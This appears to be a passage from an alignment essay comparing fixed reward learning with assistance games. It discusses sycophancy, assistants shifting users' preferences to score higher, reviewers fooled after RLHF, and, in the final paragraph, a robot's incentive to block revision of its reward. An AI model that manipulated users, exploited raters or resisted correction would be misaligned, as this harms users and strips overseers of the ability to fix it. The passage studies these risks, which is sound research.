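| Learning ends | When the designers choose | When the machine expects no more useful evidence |

In theory, assistance handles private knowledge better. In the software example, an assistant scored on the user's true reward would show the errors, because showing them earns a reward of 1 and hiding them earns 0. But developers need to know the true reward to score an assistant this way, and outside a game like AssistanceZero's, they don't. If they trained an assistant on real people's ratings instead, they would face the same problem as with Lang and colleagues' agent.

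Assistance is at a disadvantage on steering because it learns from the person it serves, and so can discover what persuades her. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Designers using fixed reward learning can choose independent raters, but an assistant has to learn from Ruth herself.

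When a robot's model of the human is wrong, whether it should keep learning or have a fixed reward depends on what evidence comes next. Suppose the designers of the phone robot freeze its reward after five evenings. If Ruth then says she would rather read, only a robot that is still learning can revise its estimate of what she wants. But if she says nothing for another fifteen evenings, that robot becomes far more confident in its wrong estimate, while the frozen robot's confidence stays the same. Continued learning helps only if the new evidence is better than the old, or if the robot gets better at interpreting it.

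Neither design solves the problem of changing preferences. A fixed reward reflects what the person wanted when the designers learned it, so it protects Bob only if they learned it before his conversion. An assistant scored on current preferences could follow Nadia's new tastes, but it may also score higher by changing them.

### The case for freezing and revising

Defenders of fixed reward learning can propose freezing the reward only for a limited period, restricting how hard the machine optimises it, and having people outside the system revise it.

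They would point out that reviewers can test a fixed reward before deployment and know it will be the same next week, whereas an assistant's estimate may change after every conversation. Reviewers can also take their time, inspect full logs and compare many users, so the result depends less on what a machine infers from one person's behaviour. If the assistant's human model is wrong, Ruth may be unable to correct it from inside the assistance game, but outside reviewers could replace the whole model.

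This case is strong when people can check the machine's work, but it weakens as the capability gap grows, because reviewers are fallible too. Suppose five reviewers each accept a wrong answer as often as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did in the first question task. If their mistakes were independent, all five would accept it about 1% of the time before RLHF and 12% afterwards. The actual rates are probably higher, because training teaches the model to exploit weaknesses that people share.

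Restricting optimisation reduces the danger, but Marklund and colleagues point out that it also limits how useful the machine can be. A competitor who optimises harder may get better results until overoptimisation sets in.

The machine also has to accept the revision. If recycling earns the robot 10 every evening and a revised reward would stop it from recycling, preventing the revision is worth 10 an evening by its current reward. Everitt and colleagues' agent avoids this incentive because it ignores future changes to its reward. Developers would have to ensure that a trained machine plans this way. An uncertain assistant would at least treat the attempt to revise it as evidence that it had misunderstood what people want.
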